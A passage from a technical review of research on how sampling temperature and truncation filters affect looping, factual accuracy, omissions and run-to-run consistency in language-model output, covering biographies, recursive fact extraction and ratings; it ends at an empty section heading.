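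| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

In eight of the ten cases, loops became less common with every increase in temperature. The largest ratio, 48 to 1 for GLM 4.7, compares 2.59% with a rate close to zero. The ratio for Llama 3.1 8B is only about 7 to 1, but the practical difference is greater because about one answer in seven was unusable at T = 0. With 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no loops at any temperature.

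A loop usually leaves the reader with no answer rather than a false one, so in a profile it would appear as an omission. Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. The loop rates support this compromise for long documents and for models prone to looping, but the fabrication rates do not.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often over thousands of tokens. Decoding settings apply to every one of those tokens, so sampling can change the reasoning as well as the answer. Longer working also gives the model more chances to fall into a loop. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that model providers usually suggest temperatures from 0.6 to 1, partly to avoid loops. The common advice to use T = 0 for facts therefore conflicts with what providers usually recommend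 for these models.

There are only a few tests, mostly small ones on mathematics and logic. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) has the clearest result in favour of sampling. The researchers compressed Qwen3-32B to about two bits per weight. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, reduced the share of answers with loops from 28.8% to 18.0%, and shortened the average answer from about 10,200 tokens to 7,300. Compression this strong is unusual and may itself cause loops. A smaller model with the same compression looped or ran out of space almost every time at both temperatures, and its accuracy stayed at 16% to 17%.

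Without such compression, the effects are smaller and go in both directions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding with three runs at T = 0.6. With sampling, a small DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 95.0% to 97.2%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs. It gave the same answer in all three runs on 93% of the puzzles. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model that wrote out its steps, fell from 66.7% to 60.0% on mathematics problems, and it gave the same answer in all three runs on only 75% of them.

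*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate temperatures work best for mathematics. Accuracy was 31.4% at T = 0, 32.1% at 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1.0. With 156 answers per temperature, those percentages correspond to 49, 50, 50 and 46 correct answers. The difference between 0 and 0.4 is one correct answer, which is too small to justify preferring 0.4.

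### Changing top-k or top-p alone

Experiments that change only top-k or top-p are rare. Li and colleagues ran one on three of their models, setting k to 2, 5 or 10 and, separately, p to 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0. Except on creative writing and some instruction-following tests, accuracy changed with temperature in nearly the same way whatever the filter, with correlations mostly above 0.9. Correlation compares only the shapes of the curves, so a filter that lowered accuracy by ten points at every temperature would still give a correlation of 1. The researchers also kept k at 5 while they varied p, so top-p was applied to at most five tokens.

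More studies compare one type of filter with another, and the differences appear mainly above T = 1. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* hid 16 labelled values in novels of up to a million tokens and asked models for each one. At T = 1, models found about the same share of the values with every filter. At T = 1.5 and a million tokens, they found 73% with min-p, 59% with top-p and 48% with no filter. Longer texts were harder because the models were less certain of the value, and a loose filter let in wrong digits. Under greedy decoding, the entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.02 nats with 8,000 tokens to 0.37 with a million.

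The same study tested top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit. On competition mathematics, six models averaged 40.2% with this filter at T = 1.3 and 39.6% at T = 1. A strict filter can therefore cancel most of the effect of a higher temperature, even over long chains of reasoning.

Top-p offers much less protection against high temperatures. In *Top-H Decoding* (2025), accuracy with top-p on school mathematics and graduate-level science questions fell by as much as 74% at T = 2. *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that multi-step arithmetic failed at lower temperatures than the science questions did. Both papers promote new filters and compare them with top-p and min-p. Most of the new filters' advantage comes at temperatures that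 few people would choose for factual work.

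## Experiments on longer free text

A biography can include many different facts, whereas the answer to a question about a birth year only has to state the year. Changing a decoding setting can therefore change which claims a biography contains, and how many, as well as whether they are true.

These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose that at T = 0 a model makes 20 claims about a person, and 19 are true. At T = 1 it makes the same 20 claims and adds 20 obscure ones, of which 17 are true and three are false. Accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, although none of the original claims has changed.

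### Continuing sentences from Wikipedia

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy decoding with top-p sampling at p = 0.9. It gave five models 16,000 sentences on subjects with Wikipedia articles and had the models continue the text. Half of the sentences were true, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath", and half were false. The models had between 126 million and 530 billion parameters and were trained on the same collection of text, without instruction training.

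The researchers scored the continuations in two ways. The name error is the share of names in the continuations that do not appear in the subject's Wikipedia article. The entailment rate is the share of continuations that follow from the most relevant sentences in that article, according to an entailment model. The table gives the results for true prompts as percentages, along with how often the continuations ended in repeated text.

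| Parameters | Name error, top-p | Name error, greedy | Entailed, top-p | Entailed, greedy | Repetition, top-p | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7 | 48.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 59.1 |
| 357 million | 56.7 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 0.6 | 45.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4 | 39.9 | 2.9 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 33.1 |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6 | 28.1 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 0.1 | 19.4 |
| 530 billion | 33.3 | 20.9 | 11.8 | 31.9 | 0.1 | 15.9 |

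At every model size, the name error was 12 to 15 points higher with sampling than with greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, the model with 8.3 billion parameters made fewer name errors than the largest model, 64 times its size, made with sampling.

Greedy decoding also produced far more repetition. After the sentence about lung cancer, the largest model repeatedly wrote the same estimate of yearly diagnoses in the United States. After the false prompt "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", it wrote that too much red meat, sugar and fat would also prevent cancer. Across all the false prompts, its name error rose to 28.0% with greedy decoding and 40.5% with sampling.

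Some errors remained because the most probable name was wrong. With greedy decoding, the largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of its actual author, Nicholas Sparks.

Part of the gap between the two methods may come from which claims they produce rather than how accurate those claims are. The name error counts a true statement as wrong if it names someone the article doesn't mention. Sampled text probably drifts off topic more often. For example, after the lung cancer sentence, the sampled continuation moved on to oxygen masks and included an invitation to learn more. The entailment rate has a similar limit, because a continuation can be true without following from the article.

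The researchers compared both measures with human judgement. One researcher checked 200 continuations against Wikipedia, and the correlation with those labels was 0.81 for entailment and −0.77 for name errors. The correlations fell to 0.47 and −0.46 when the labels came from a majority vote that included two paid workers. Chang and colleagues point out that the scoring program is also limited because it checks only the first sentence after the prompt. When they scored three sentences in their own experiments, the overall pattern was similar.

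### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. Almost anything can start a sentence, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is", only a few continuations are true. They designed factual-nucleus sampling, a form of top-p in which p falls as the sentence goes on:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the decay rate and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the method works as follows.

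1. The first token of a sentence uses p = 0.9.
2. Each later token multiplies p by 0.9, so p is 0.81 at the second token, 0.59 at the fifth and 0.35 at the tenth.
3. At the twelfth token p reaches the floor of 0.3 and stays there.
4. After a full stop, p returns to 0.9 for the next sentence.

At p = 0.3, the filter keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.3. Decoding near the end of a long sentence is therefore close to greedy, with the same risk of repeating an error on every run.

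Lee and colleagues tested each part of the method on the model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows the results for true prompts with p and λ both at 0.9. Diversity is the proportion of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of a prompt. Greedy decoding produces the same continuation all ten times, so it can score at most 0.1.

| Decoding | Name error (%) | Entailed (%) | Repetition (%) | Diversity |
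|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9 | 12.9 | 33.1 | 0.05 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 52.4 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| Decay only | 41.1 | 10.8 | 30.7 | 0.43 |
| Decay and reset | 41.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 0.52 |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1 | 10.1 | 7.1 | 0.55 |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.78 |

With a floor of 0.3, the full method removed about four-fifths of the name errors that top-p sampling had added, and it produced much less repetition than greedy decoding. Most of the reduction in repetition came from the reset.

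Any method with a lower average p should make fewer errors, so these figures alone don't support the idea about late tokens. The comparison with ordinary top-p at constant values from 0.3 to 0.9 is a better test. Factual-nucleus sampling had fewer name errors at the same diversity, which suggests that where the randomness falls within a sentence matters. A reversed schedule, strict at the start of a sentence and loose at the end, would test this more directly, but the published variations only remove or adjust parts of the method.

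Later results are less favourable. Chang and colleagues tried factual-nucleus sampling on Pythia 6.9B, another model without instruction training, and found that it beat top-p only at low diversity. They also doubt that the assumption holds in every language or in computer code. Even in English, a sentence like "Bergen was her birthplace" puts the fact in the first word, where the method allows the most randomness.

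### Setting the randomness token by token

Chang and colleagues' own method, REAL sampling, sets p from an estimate of how much of the model's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Uncertainty about the next token tends to fall as models get larger, so the researchers trained a small model to predict this decline and extend it to an infinitely large model. The uncertainty that remains at that size should come from the text itself, and any additional uncertainty in the actual model is a sign of missing knowledge.

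The method sets p to exp(−d/T), where d is the excess uncertainty and T is a strictness setting separate from the sampling temperature. With no excess, p is 1 and the filter removes nothing. With an excess of one nat and T = 2, p is 0.61.

REAL sampling gave modest gains. On Pythia 6.9B, its name error was 38.9%, compared with 40.2% for top-p at 0.6, which gave similar diversity. In a human comparison on 100 prompts, reviewers rated REAL sampling more factual in 26% of judgements and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

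In *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) adjust the temperature instead. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and they measure how much each layer's prediction differs from the final one. In "Sir Isaac Newton formulated the laws of motion, and he was from England", the differences were large for "Isaac" and "England" and much smaller for "Sir". They lower the temperature where the differences are large.

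On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were both true and informative rose from 40.3% to 44.2% with top-p at 0.9. The wording also became more varied, so the gain can't come simply from a lower temperature throughout. In the example, "Isaac" is the second word and "England" is the last, which again suggests that position in the sentence is only a rough guide to where the facts are.

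### Biographies scored claim by claim

Instruction training concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so chat models may not show the large gap that Lee and colleagues found. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) had Llama2-7B-Chat write biographies of 500 people. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits each one into claims and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports. They tried several values for each setting and reported the best result.

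| Method | Best value | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none to set | 44.7 |
| Temperature | T = 0.5 | 45.1 |
| Top-p | p = 0.8 | 44.8 |
| Top-k | k = 5 | 44.1 |
| Beam search | 8 partial answers | 47.8 |

Greedy decoding and the three common kinds of sampling scored within one point of each other. The researchers chose the best value for each sampling method on the same biographies they used for the comparison, which slightly favours sampling because greedy decoding has no setting to tune. The best values for top-p and top-k were also the strictest they tried, so looser values may have done worse.

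Beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and looks for a complete answer with a high probability, scored three points higher. Shi and colleagues conclude that methods without random draws produce fewer false claims, because the three highest scores all came from such methods. However, greedy decoding also makes no random draws, and it scored slightly below temperature sampling. The result therefore supports searching for a more probable complete answer but is little evidence for setting T = 0.

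Llama 2 dates from 2023, and few published tests count the claims in current models' long answers at several temperatures. The closest recent result is from *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested four open-weight models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge at T = 0 and T = 1, with everything else fixed. The share of answers with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points for any model. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it was 15.8% at T = 0 and 16.0% at T = 1.

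That is good evidence that temperature has little effect on average recall in this range. It doesn't show how many individual answers changed, because gains and losses could cancel out. The measure also doesn't count the false claims in each answer, because it classifies answers as a whole.

Some results suggest the opposite. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) reports that greedy decoding and beam search lead to fewer hallucinations than sampling. Neither paper counts how many claims an answer contains and how many of them are true.

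Indirect evidence also comes from models whose probabilities became flatter for another reason. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J 6B, an older model, to write Wikipedia-style articles. They trained one version normally and others with added noise, which protects the privacy of the training data. The noise spread the model's probability over more tokens. At T = 0.3, 37.7% of claims in articles on AI topics were supported with ordinary training, compared with 31.6% with the strictest privacy setting.

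Like the noise added in private training, a higher temperature flattens the probabilities, but the noise also kept the model from learning some facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that the privately trained models tended to repeat the same false claims, whereas sampling at a high temperature would probably produce more varied errors.

Most other studies of long answers use a single setting, so they can't show the effect of changing it. *VeriFact* (2025) sampled every model at T = 1.0, because greedy decoding made some of them repeat themselves. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) sampled five biographies of each person at T = 0.9. On average, the five biographies shared seven passages of about eight words each. Without runs at other temperatures, there is no way to tell how much of the variation in the rest of the text was due to the setting.

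The missing experiment would have a current model write about the same people several times at each temperature and top-p value, and would count true claims, false claims and omissions separately.

### Longer answers contain riskier claims

Such an experiment would also have to account for length. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so sampling did not cause the four-point fall in accuracy they found between GPT-4o's biographies of about 100 words and those of about 500. That fall is also larger than the one-point spread between greedy decoding and ordinary sampling in Shi and colleagues' biographies, though the two studies used different models. A temperature that made answers much longer could appear to harm accuracy without making any particular claim less reliable.

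Descriptions of other subjects, such as viruses, were less affected. Their accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.9% over the same range of lengths.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether more preceding text lowers accuracy. They had the model write about a person's early life and then add 200 words about the person's career, and they scored only the career section. When the early-life section grew from about 100 words to about 400, accuracy in the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

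They then kept the total length the same and changed the number of topics. Separate 400-word answers about early life and personal life had an accuracy of 82.5%, while 400-word answers that covered both topics equally had an accuracy of 85.4%. Other pairs of topics showed similar gains. This supports their explanation that the model runs out of reliable facts.

In one example, the 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gave February 2010 as the start of his service as chief justice of Andhra Pradesh. The 200-word version put his appointment in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues marked as false. Both answers were generated with greedy decoding, so sampling isn't always the reason a short and a long answer differ.

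The source used for checking can exaggerate the effect of length. FActScore checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, and obscure claims are more likely to be missing from it. The page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't mention who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, so a correct statement about the director counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues' method searches the web for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. It agreed with human reviewers on 89% of claims, compared with 70% for FActScore. If a higher temperature led to more obscure claims, FActScore could show a drop in accuracy that was partly due to missing sources.

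### Making the comparison fair

Researchers can remove much of the problem by requesting a fixed length and checking that the answers match it. They also need to count the claims, because two 200-word answers can contain different numbers of facts. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) and *It's All Training* (2026) both measure the number of facts and the share that are correct.

Another approach combines the two in one score. VeriScore, the measure in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), uses two quantities:

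- P, the share of claims that are supported
- R, the number of supported claims divided by an expected number K, up to a maximum of 1

The final score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). In the example at the start of this section, 19 of 20 claims were true at T = 0 and 36 of 40 at T = 1. If K is 15, the lower temperature scores higher, at 0.97 against 0.95. If K is 30, the higher temperature does, at 0.95 against 0.76. A combined score therefore depends on an assumption about how much detail a reader wants, and the separate counts are more informative for someone comparing settings.

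*VeriFact* measures coverage more directly by checking how many facts from a fixed reference list appear in the answer. This would show whether a setting made the model leave out important claims, whereas a score based on K counts any true claim, however trivial.

Experiments should also count refusals separately. When a model declines to describe someone, Ghosh and colleagues score the answer as 100% accurate, with zero true claims. Under that rule, a temperature that made the model decline more often would appear to improve accuracy.

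Statistical precision depends more on the number of people covered than on the number of claims. Fifty biographies with 40 claims each contain 2,000 claims, but a model tends to know some people much better than others. If the correctness of any two claims about the same person has a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 claims give about as much information on average accuracy as 400 independent ones. *It's All Training* therefore calculates its margins of error by resampling whole subjects, and compares models on the same subjects. A test of temperature could use the same method to compare two settings of one model.

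## Studies that extract many facts about a subject repeatedly

A profile builder usually wants a list of facts about a subject, and a few researchers have repeatedly asked models for such lists. Giordano and Razniewski, whose lists about ancient Babylon illustrated the similarity measures above, ran the most thorough test. They repeated the whole extraction ten times at T = 0 and ten times at T = 1.0. The runs at T = 1.0 differed from each other by almost the same amount as the runs at T = 0.

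### How the extraction works

The model outputs each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "Hammurabi", "ruled" and "Babylon". One run has four steps.

1. A program gives the model a starting subject, in this case Hammurabi, and asks for every fact it knows about him. The prompt says to expect 50 to 100 triples or more for very popular subjects and five or ten for obscure ones. If the model doesn't know the subject, or the subject is off topic, it should return an empty list.
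2. The model sorts the objects of these triples. It separates named entities that belong to the topic, such as kings, gods and cities, from dates and descriptive phrases.
3. Each new entity becomes a subject, and the program asks for every fact about it.
4. The run ends when no new entities appear.

Giordano and Razniewski used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three topics: Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. At T = 0, all ten runs on each topic ended without intervention. An average Babylon run took about three hours, reached entities 20 steps from Hammurabi, and produced about 1,670 entities and 11,700 triples.

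They added ten runs at T = 1.0 for Babylon only. In further sets of runs, they changed the starting entity, the prompt language or the model.

### Nearly the same overlap at both temperatures

The researchers compared every pair of runs within each set. The table gives the results for named entities when the subject was Babylon. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the exact names, and a close match is a name whose embedding is nearly identical to that of a name in the other run.

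| What differed between the runs | Average entities per run | Overlap | Close matches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, T = 0 | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58.3 |
| Nothing, T = 1.0 | 1,706 | 0.32 | 57.2 |
| Starting entity | 1,683 | 0.33 | 57.9 |
| Model | 1,122 | 0.27 | 49.7 |
| Prompt language | 3,896 | 0.01 | 21.8 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered the overlap by 0.01 and the close matches by about one percentage point. The drop in overlap is negligible, because the overlap between pairs of runs at T = 0 already varied with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lists didn't get noticeably longer either: the number of triples rose by 2%, while the standard deviation between identical runs at T = 0 was 12%.

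In Giordano and Razniewski's study, even two runs at T = 0 disagreed on a large share of the entities. An overlap of 0.33 between lists of equal length means that only about half of the names in each list appear in the other. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the method is highly robust to temperature, but only in the sense that temperature added almost nothing to this variation.

That variation comes from the hosted service, where small rounding differences can change a greedy answer. Messina and Scotta estimated that the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model in the same family, was equivalent to a temperature of only 0.075, which seems too low to change half the entities. The change is so large partly because each run consists of well over a thousand requests, and a change in one answer affects which requests come later.

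The figure of 0.32 measures how much the T = 1.0 runs agreed with each other. Giordano and Razniewski don't report how much those runs agreed with the T = 0 runs. Even if the higher temperature had consistently replaced some entities with others, runs at the same temperature could still have overlapped by about a third. Comparing the existing runs across the two temperatures would show whether this happened.

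A smaller test on supplied documents also found differences between runs at T = 0. In *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026), a model extracted entities from the same document twice at each of two temperatures. It extracted 94 and 91 entities at T = 0.2, and 86 and 83 at T = 0. The descriptions of the entities also changed. Both runs at the higher temperature produced more entities, but the paper notes that two runs per setting can't separate an effect of temperature from ordinary variation between runs.

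### How one missing entity removes others

The model is asked about an entity only if it appeared in an earlier answer. If a run leaves out a minor king, for example, it also misses every fact about him and any entity that would have appeared only in those facts.

If an entity is ten steps from Hammurabi along a single path, and each step appears in 95% of runs, the entity will appear in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰), and two runs will both include it only 36% of the time. At 20 steps, it will appear in 36% of runs. This calculation exaggerates the problem for well-connected entities such as the city of Ur, because a run that misses one path to them will probably find another.

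Giordano and Razniewski looked at 20 randomly chosen entities that appeared in the first Babylon run but not the second, and traced the reason for each:

- Ten were missing because the second run never reached the entities that had led to them. Tushratta, a king of Mitanni, had three such parent entities in the first run, and the second run contained none of them.
- Three were missing because a fact that would have named them was absent or worded differently.
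- Two were in the second run, but the model had classified them as ordinary phrases and asked nothing further about them.
- Five were in the second run under a slightly different name, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk".

Recursion therefore accounts for at least half of this small sample, and different wording for a quarter. Wording accounts for even less in the automatic comparison, where 152 (14%) of the 1,060 names found only in the first run had a close match in the second. Most of the differences were omissions rather than paraphrases.

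Recursion makes the temperature result harder to interpret. Runs that started from different entities, such as the Akkadian language or the Hanging Gardens, overlapped as much as runs that all started from Hammurabi. Overlap after a thousand requests therefore seems to be a poor measure of a single difference at the start. Temperature, however, affects every request. If T = 1.0 had made each list much more variable than it already was, recursion should have magnified that variation and reduced the overlap. It did not, which is indirect evidence that temperature had little effect on each list for this model. Comparing the individual lists at both temperatures would be more direct, but Giordano and Razniewski published such lists only for T = 0.

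### Omission in the Hammurabi lists

The lists about Hammurabi are the most useful part of the study for anyone building profiles. They come from the first request in each run, which was worded identically all ten times, so recursion can't have affected them. Even so, the lists ranged from 14 to 40 triples. The shortest and longest are the two compared earlier, and the longest contains every triple in the shortest plus 26 more.

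Other pairs had less in common. In one pair, the runs produced 33 and 17 triples and shared only three. On average, a run produced 28 triples, and two runs shared about 10. Only exact matches count as shared, so facts that the two runs worded differently are left out. None of the study's measures separates contradictions from omissions, so it is unknown how often two runs gave conflicting dates for Hammurabi.

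Two other subjects show how uneven the variation is. Eight of the ten runs included the same ten triples about Ereshkigal, the goddess of the underworld, and five of those eight had no other triples about her. Two runs included the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a monster from the Epic of Gilgamesh, and the other eight included none. Some of those eight may have listed the creature under its more common name, the Bull of Heaven. Otherwise, the model gave identical facts when the program asked about the creature, but in most runs the program didn't ask.

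Across all subjects, few triples appeared in every run. About 28% of the triples in an average Babylon run appeared in none of the other nine, and only 10% appeared in all ten. The DAX 40 runs were more stable, with both figures at about 18%. These figures count only exact matches between runs at temperature 0.

### Popular entities vary less

Giordano and Razniewski measured an entity's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They put entities missing from Wikidata in one group and divided the rest into quarters by popularity. On Babylon, the overlap between runs rose steadily from 0.22 for the missing entities to 0.51 for the most popular quarter. Close matches rose from 48.7% to 72.3%. The increase also appeared in the runs at T = 1.0.

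The DAX 40 runs showed a similar, though not entirely steady, pattern. Close matches were about 50% for entities missing from Wikidata, 81% for the second most popular quarter and 78% for the most popular.

This fits the arithmetic of sampling, in which answers about well-known facts barely change and answers about obscure ones change often. Popularity may not be the only cause, because popular entities also have links to many others, so a run is more likely to reach them by some route. The group missing from Wikidata probably also includes some entities that never existed and odd phrasings such as "Leader of the ancient city of Babylon", which another run is unlikely to repeat word for word.

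Overall overlap also varied by topic. At T = 0, it was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for *The Big Bang Theory* and 0.51 for the DAX 40. The last two are much narrower subjects, with averages of 163 and 274 entities. A profile of one large company is probably closer to the DAX 40 runs than to the Babylon runs, but the researchers tested T = 1.0 only on Babylon.

### Changing the language or the model

Changing the prompt language cut close matches from 58.3% to 21.8%. Part of that drop comes from the measurement, because comparing names in different languages required a different embedding model. When the researchers machine-translated the names into English first, 28.1% were close matches.

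The lists also differed in size. The Turkish run produced 412 entities and the Italian run 11,759, so their Jaccard similarity could not have exceeded 0.04 even if the Italian list had contained every Turkish entry. The researchers stopped the Italian, German and French runs, which had not finished after 96 hours. These runs kept producing small variations on existing entities, such as "the government of Elam" and then "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Even with these qualifications, language had a much larger effect than temperature.

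The comparison between models gave 49.7% close matches, but it covers only GPT-4.1-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, the three models whose runs finished. Each model ran twice. If the average includes pairs of runs from the same model, as it seems to, the rate of close matches between different models was below 49.7%.

The other three models had not finished after 96 hours. By then, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities and 2.5 million triples, most of which Giordano and Razniewski describe as hallucinated. One of its entities was the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken 7B kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king and treating each result as a new entity. Switching to one of these models would have changed the facts far more than the temperature setting did with GPT-4.1-mini.

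### Keeping what several runs share

The researchers also tested a way to make the output more stable. They took nine of the Babylon runs at T = 0, divided them into three groups of three, and kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group. The three lists had 689, 564 and 671 entities. Close matches rose from 58.3% between single runs to 75% between these lists.

The gain came with a loss of detail, because the shared lists were only about two-fifths as long as an average run. They probably also favoured popular entities, which appear in more runs.

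In their public releases, Giordano and Razniewski used a looser rule, keeping triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. For Babylon, this reduced 53,320 different triples to 12,738, slightly more than a single run produces. They plotted the number of triples against the number of runs required and chose three because the curve bends most sharply there. This method doesn't test whether the triples are true, so the released versions keep false triples that appear in three runs and omit true ones that appear in only two.

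### How much of the extracted material is true

The Babylon study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the triples at T = 1.0 were true more or less often than those at T = 0. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined GPTKB v1.5, a collection of about 100 million triples that a team including Razniewski had extracted from GPT-4.1 by the same recursive method as the Babylon study. Average factual accuracy was 75%, and it stayed about the same for entities further from the starting point. If the Babylon lists were similarly accurate, an average run would contain nearly 3,000 false triples.

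In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) later used almost the same prompt, without recursion, to test 20 models. They checked the triples against each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision was the share of a model's triples that these sources supported, and recall was the share of the facts in the sources that the model listed. GPT-5.4 had the best combined score, with 67.1% precision and 26.4% recall. No model's recall was above 35%. An unsupported triple isn't necessarily false, because these sources don't cover everything known about a subject.

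The models did worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and its recall for people was 13.5%. It also produced 213 triples about 22 of 100 made-up subjects, such as the Milan Flying Public Transport System. Llama 4 Scout produced triples about 91 of the 100.

Each model's overall scores changed little over five runs. This fits the Babylon results, where the number of entities was fairly steady while the entities themselves changed. A model can list a quarter of the available facts in every run but list different facts each time.

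The benchmark varied reasoning effort rather than temperature. Reasoning effort is a setting in some newer models that controls how much they work through a request before answering. Raising it from low to high increased Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 17.2% to 30.6% and lowered its precision from 70.8% to 54.2%. At low effort, the model returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects, compared with 15 at high effort. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the combined score changed by less than 0.03. A setting unrelated to sampling can therefore change how many facts a model gives and how many of them are supported.

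### Ratings and other judgements

Profiles often include judgements as well as facts. For example, a profile may call a company innovative or a country's culture interesting. Two studies tested how temperature affects such judgements, and their results at first seem to disagree.

In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) had models read the release notes of phone apps to find updates that offered users something new, and app reviews to find original suggestions. The models judged 1,000 texts of each kind, and the researchers repeated this three times at each temperature. They calculated a consistency rate, which is 1 if the labels are the same in every run.

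For the model Mistral Large, the rate fell from 0.911 at T = 0 to 0.611 at T = 1.5 on reviews, and from 0.973 to 0.828 on release notes. A review could have several labels, so two runs could differ in more ways. Some of the drop may also come from badly formatted answers, which became more common as the temperature rose. At T = 2.0, the researchers had to exclude many answers because they were too far from the required format.

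Other models varied less. GPT-4.1's consistency on release notes was 0.970 at T = 0 and 0.968 at T = 1.5, and its agreement with the human labels also barely changed. Nowak and colleagues recommend temperatures of 0.5 or below when results need to be reproducible, since higher temperatures did not improve accuracy.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two were which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. They used every pair from a list of 15 countries, in both orders, and turned the choices into rankings.

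One study compared Llama 3.3 70B's answers at T = 1.0 with its answers at five lower temperatures. Between T = 0.2 and T = 0.8, countries moved by an average of only 0.20 to 0.22 places in the ranking from their positions at T = 1.0. The largest average shift was 0.54 places, at T = 0, but that setting had only one run per question, compared with 20 at the others, so its ranking may have been less precise. Of 150 statistical tests for an effect of temperature, eight were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce seven or eight.

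The context of the question mattered much more. The prompts asked the model to make its choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts were significant. On the questions of taste, countries moved about one place on average between contexts, and as many as six.

The two studies seem to disagree largely because they measured different things. Nowak and colleagues counted changes in individual labels, whereas a ranking combines thousands of choices. If a model prefers Peru to Kenya in 90% of runs at one temperature and 65% at another, its individual answers are much less consistent at the second temperature, but Peru still ranks above Kenya. Stable rankings are therefore little reassurance to someone who fills in a profile from a single run, because each entry is an individual answer. The studies also used different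 models, and the country test stopped at T = 1.0.

Neither result shows how temperature affects facts. If two runs give different birth years, at least one is wrong, but if they disagree about whether an app update is innovative, both answers may be reasonable because they depend on what "innovative" means. Nowak and colleagues counted a change as innovative only if users would notice it, but they acknowledge that other people might also include better security or faster code. Even with a shared set of written categories, the two people who labelled a sample of the reviews agreed on only 89% of them.

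The country questions show the same difference between questions with a published figure, such as life expectancy, and questions without one, such as which country has better vibes. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing context significantly shifted a country's rank in 45% of comparisons on matters of taste, but in only 17% of those on democracy and life expectancy.

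## Observations of AI services as people use them

Most people who question an AI model use an app or a search page that has no temperature control. Developers use a provider's programming interface (API), which used to offer that control, but Anthropic and OpenAI have removed it from many newer models, so nobody outside those companies can compare T = 0 with T = 1 on them. The remaining evidence comes from people who ask a service the same question many times and record how the answers differ.

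### Which models still accept the settings

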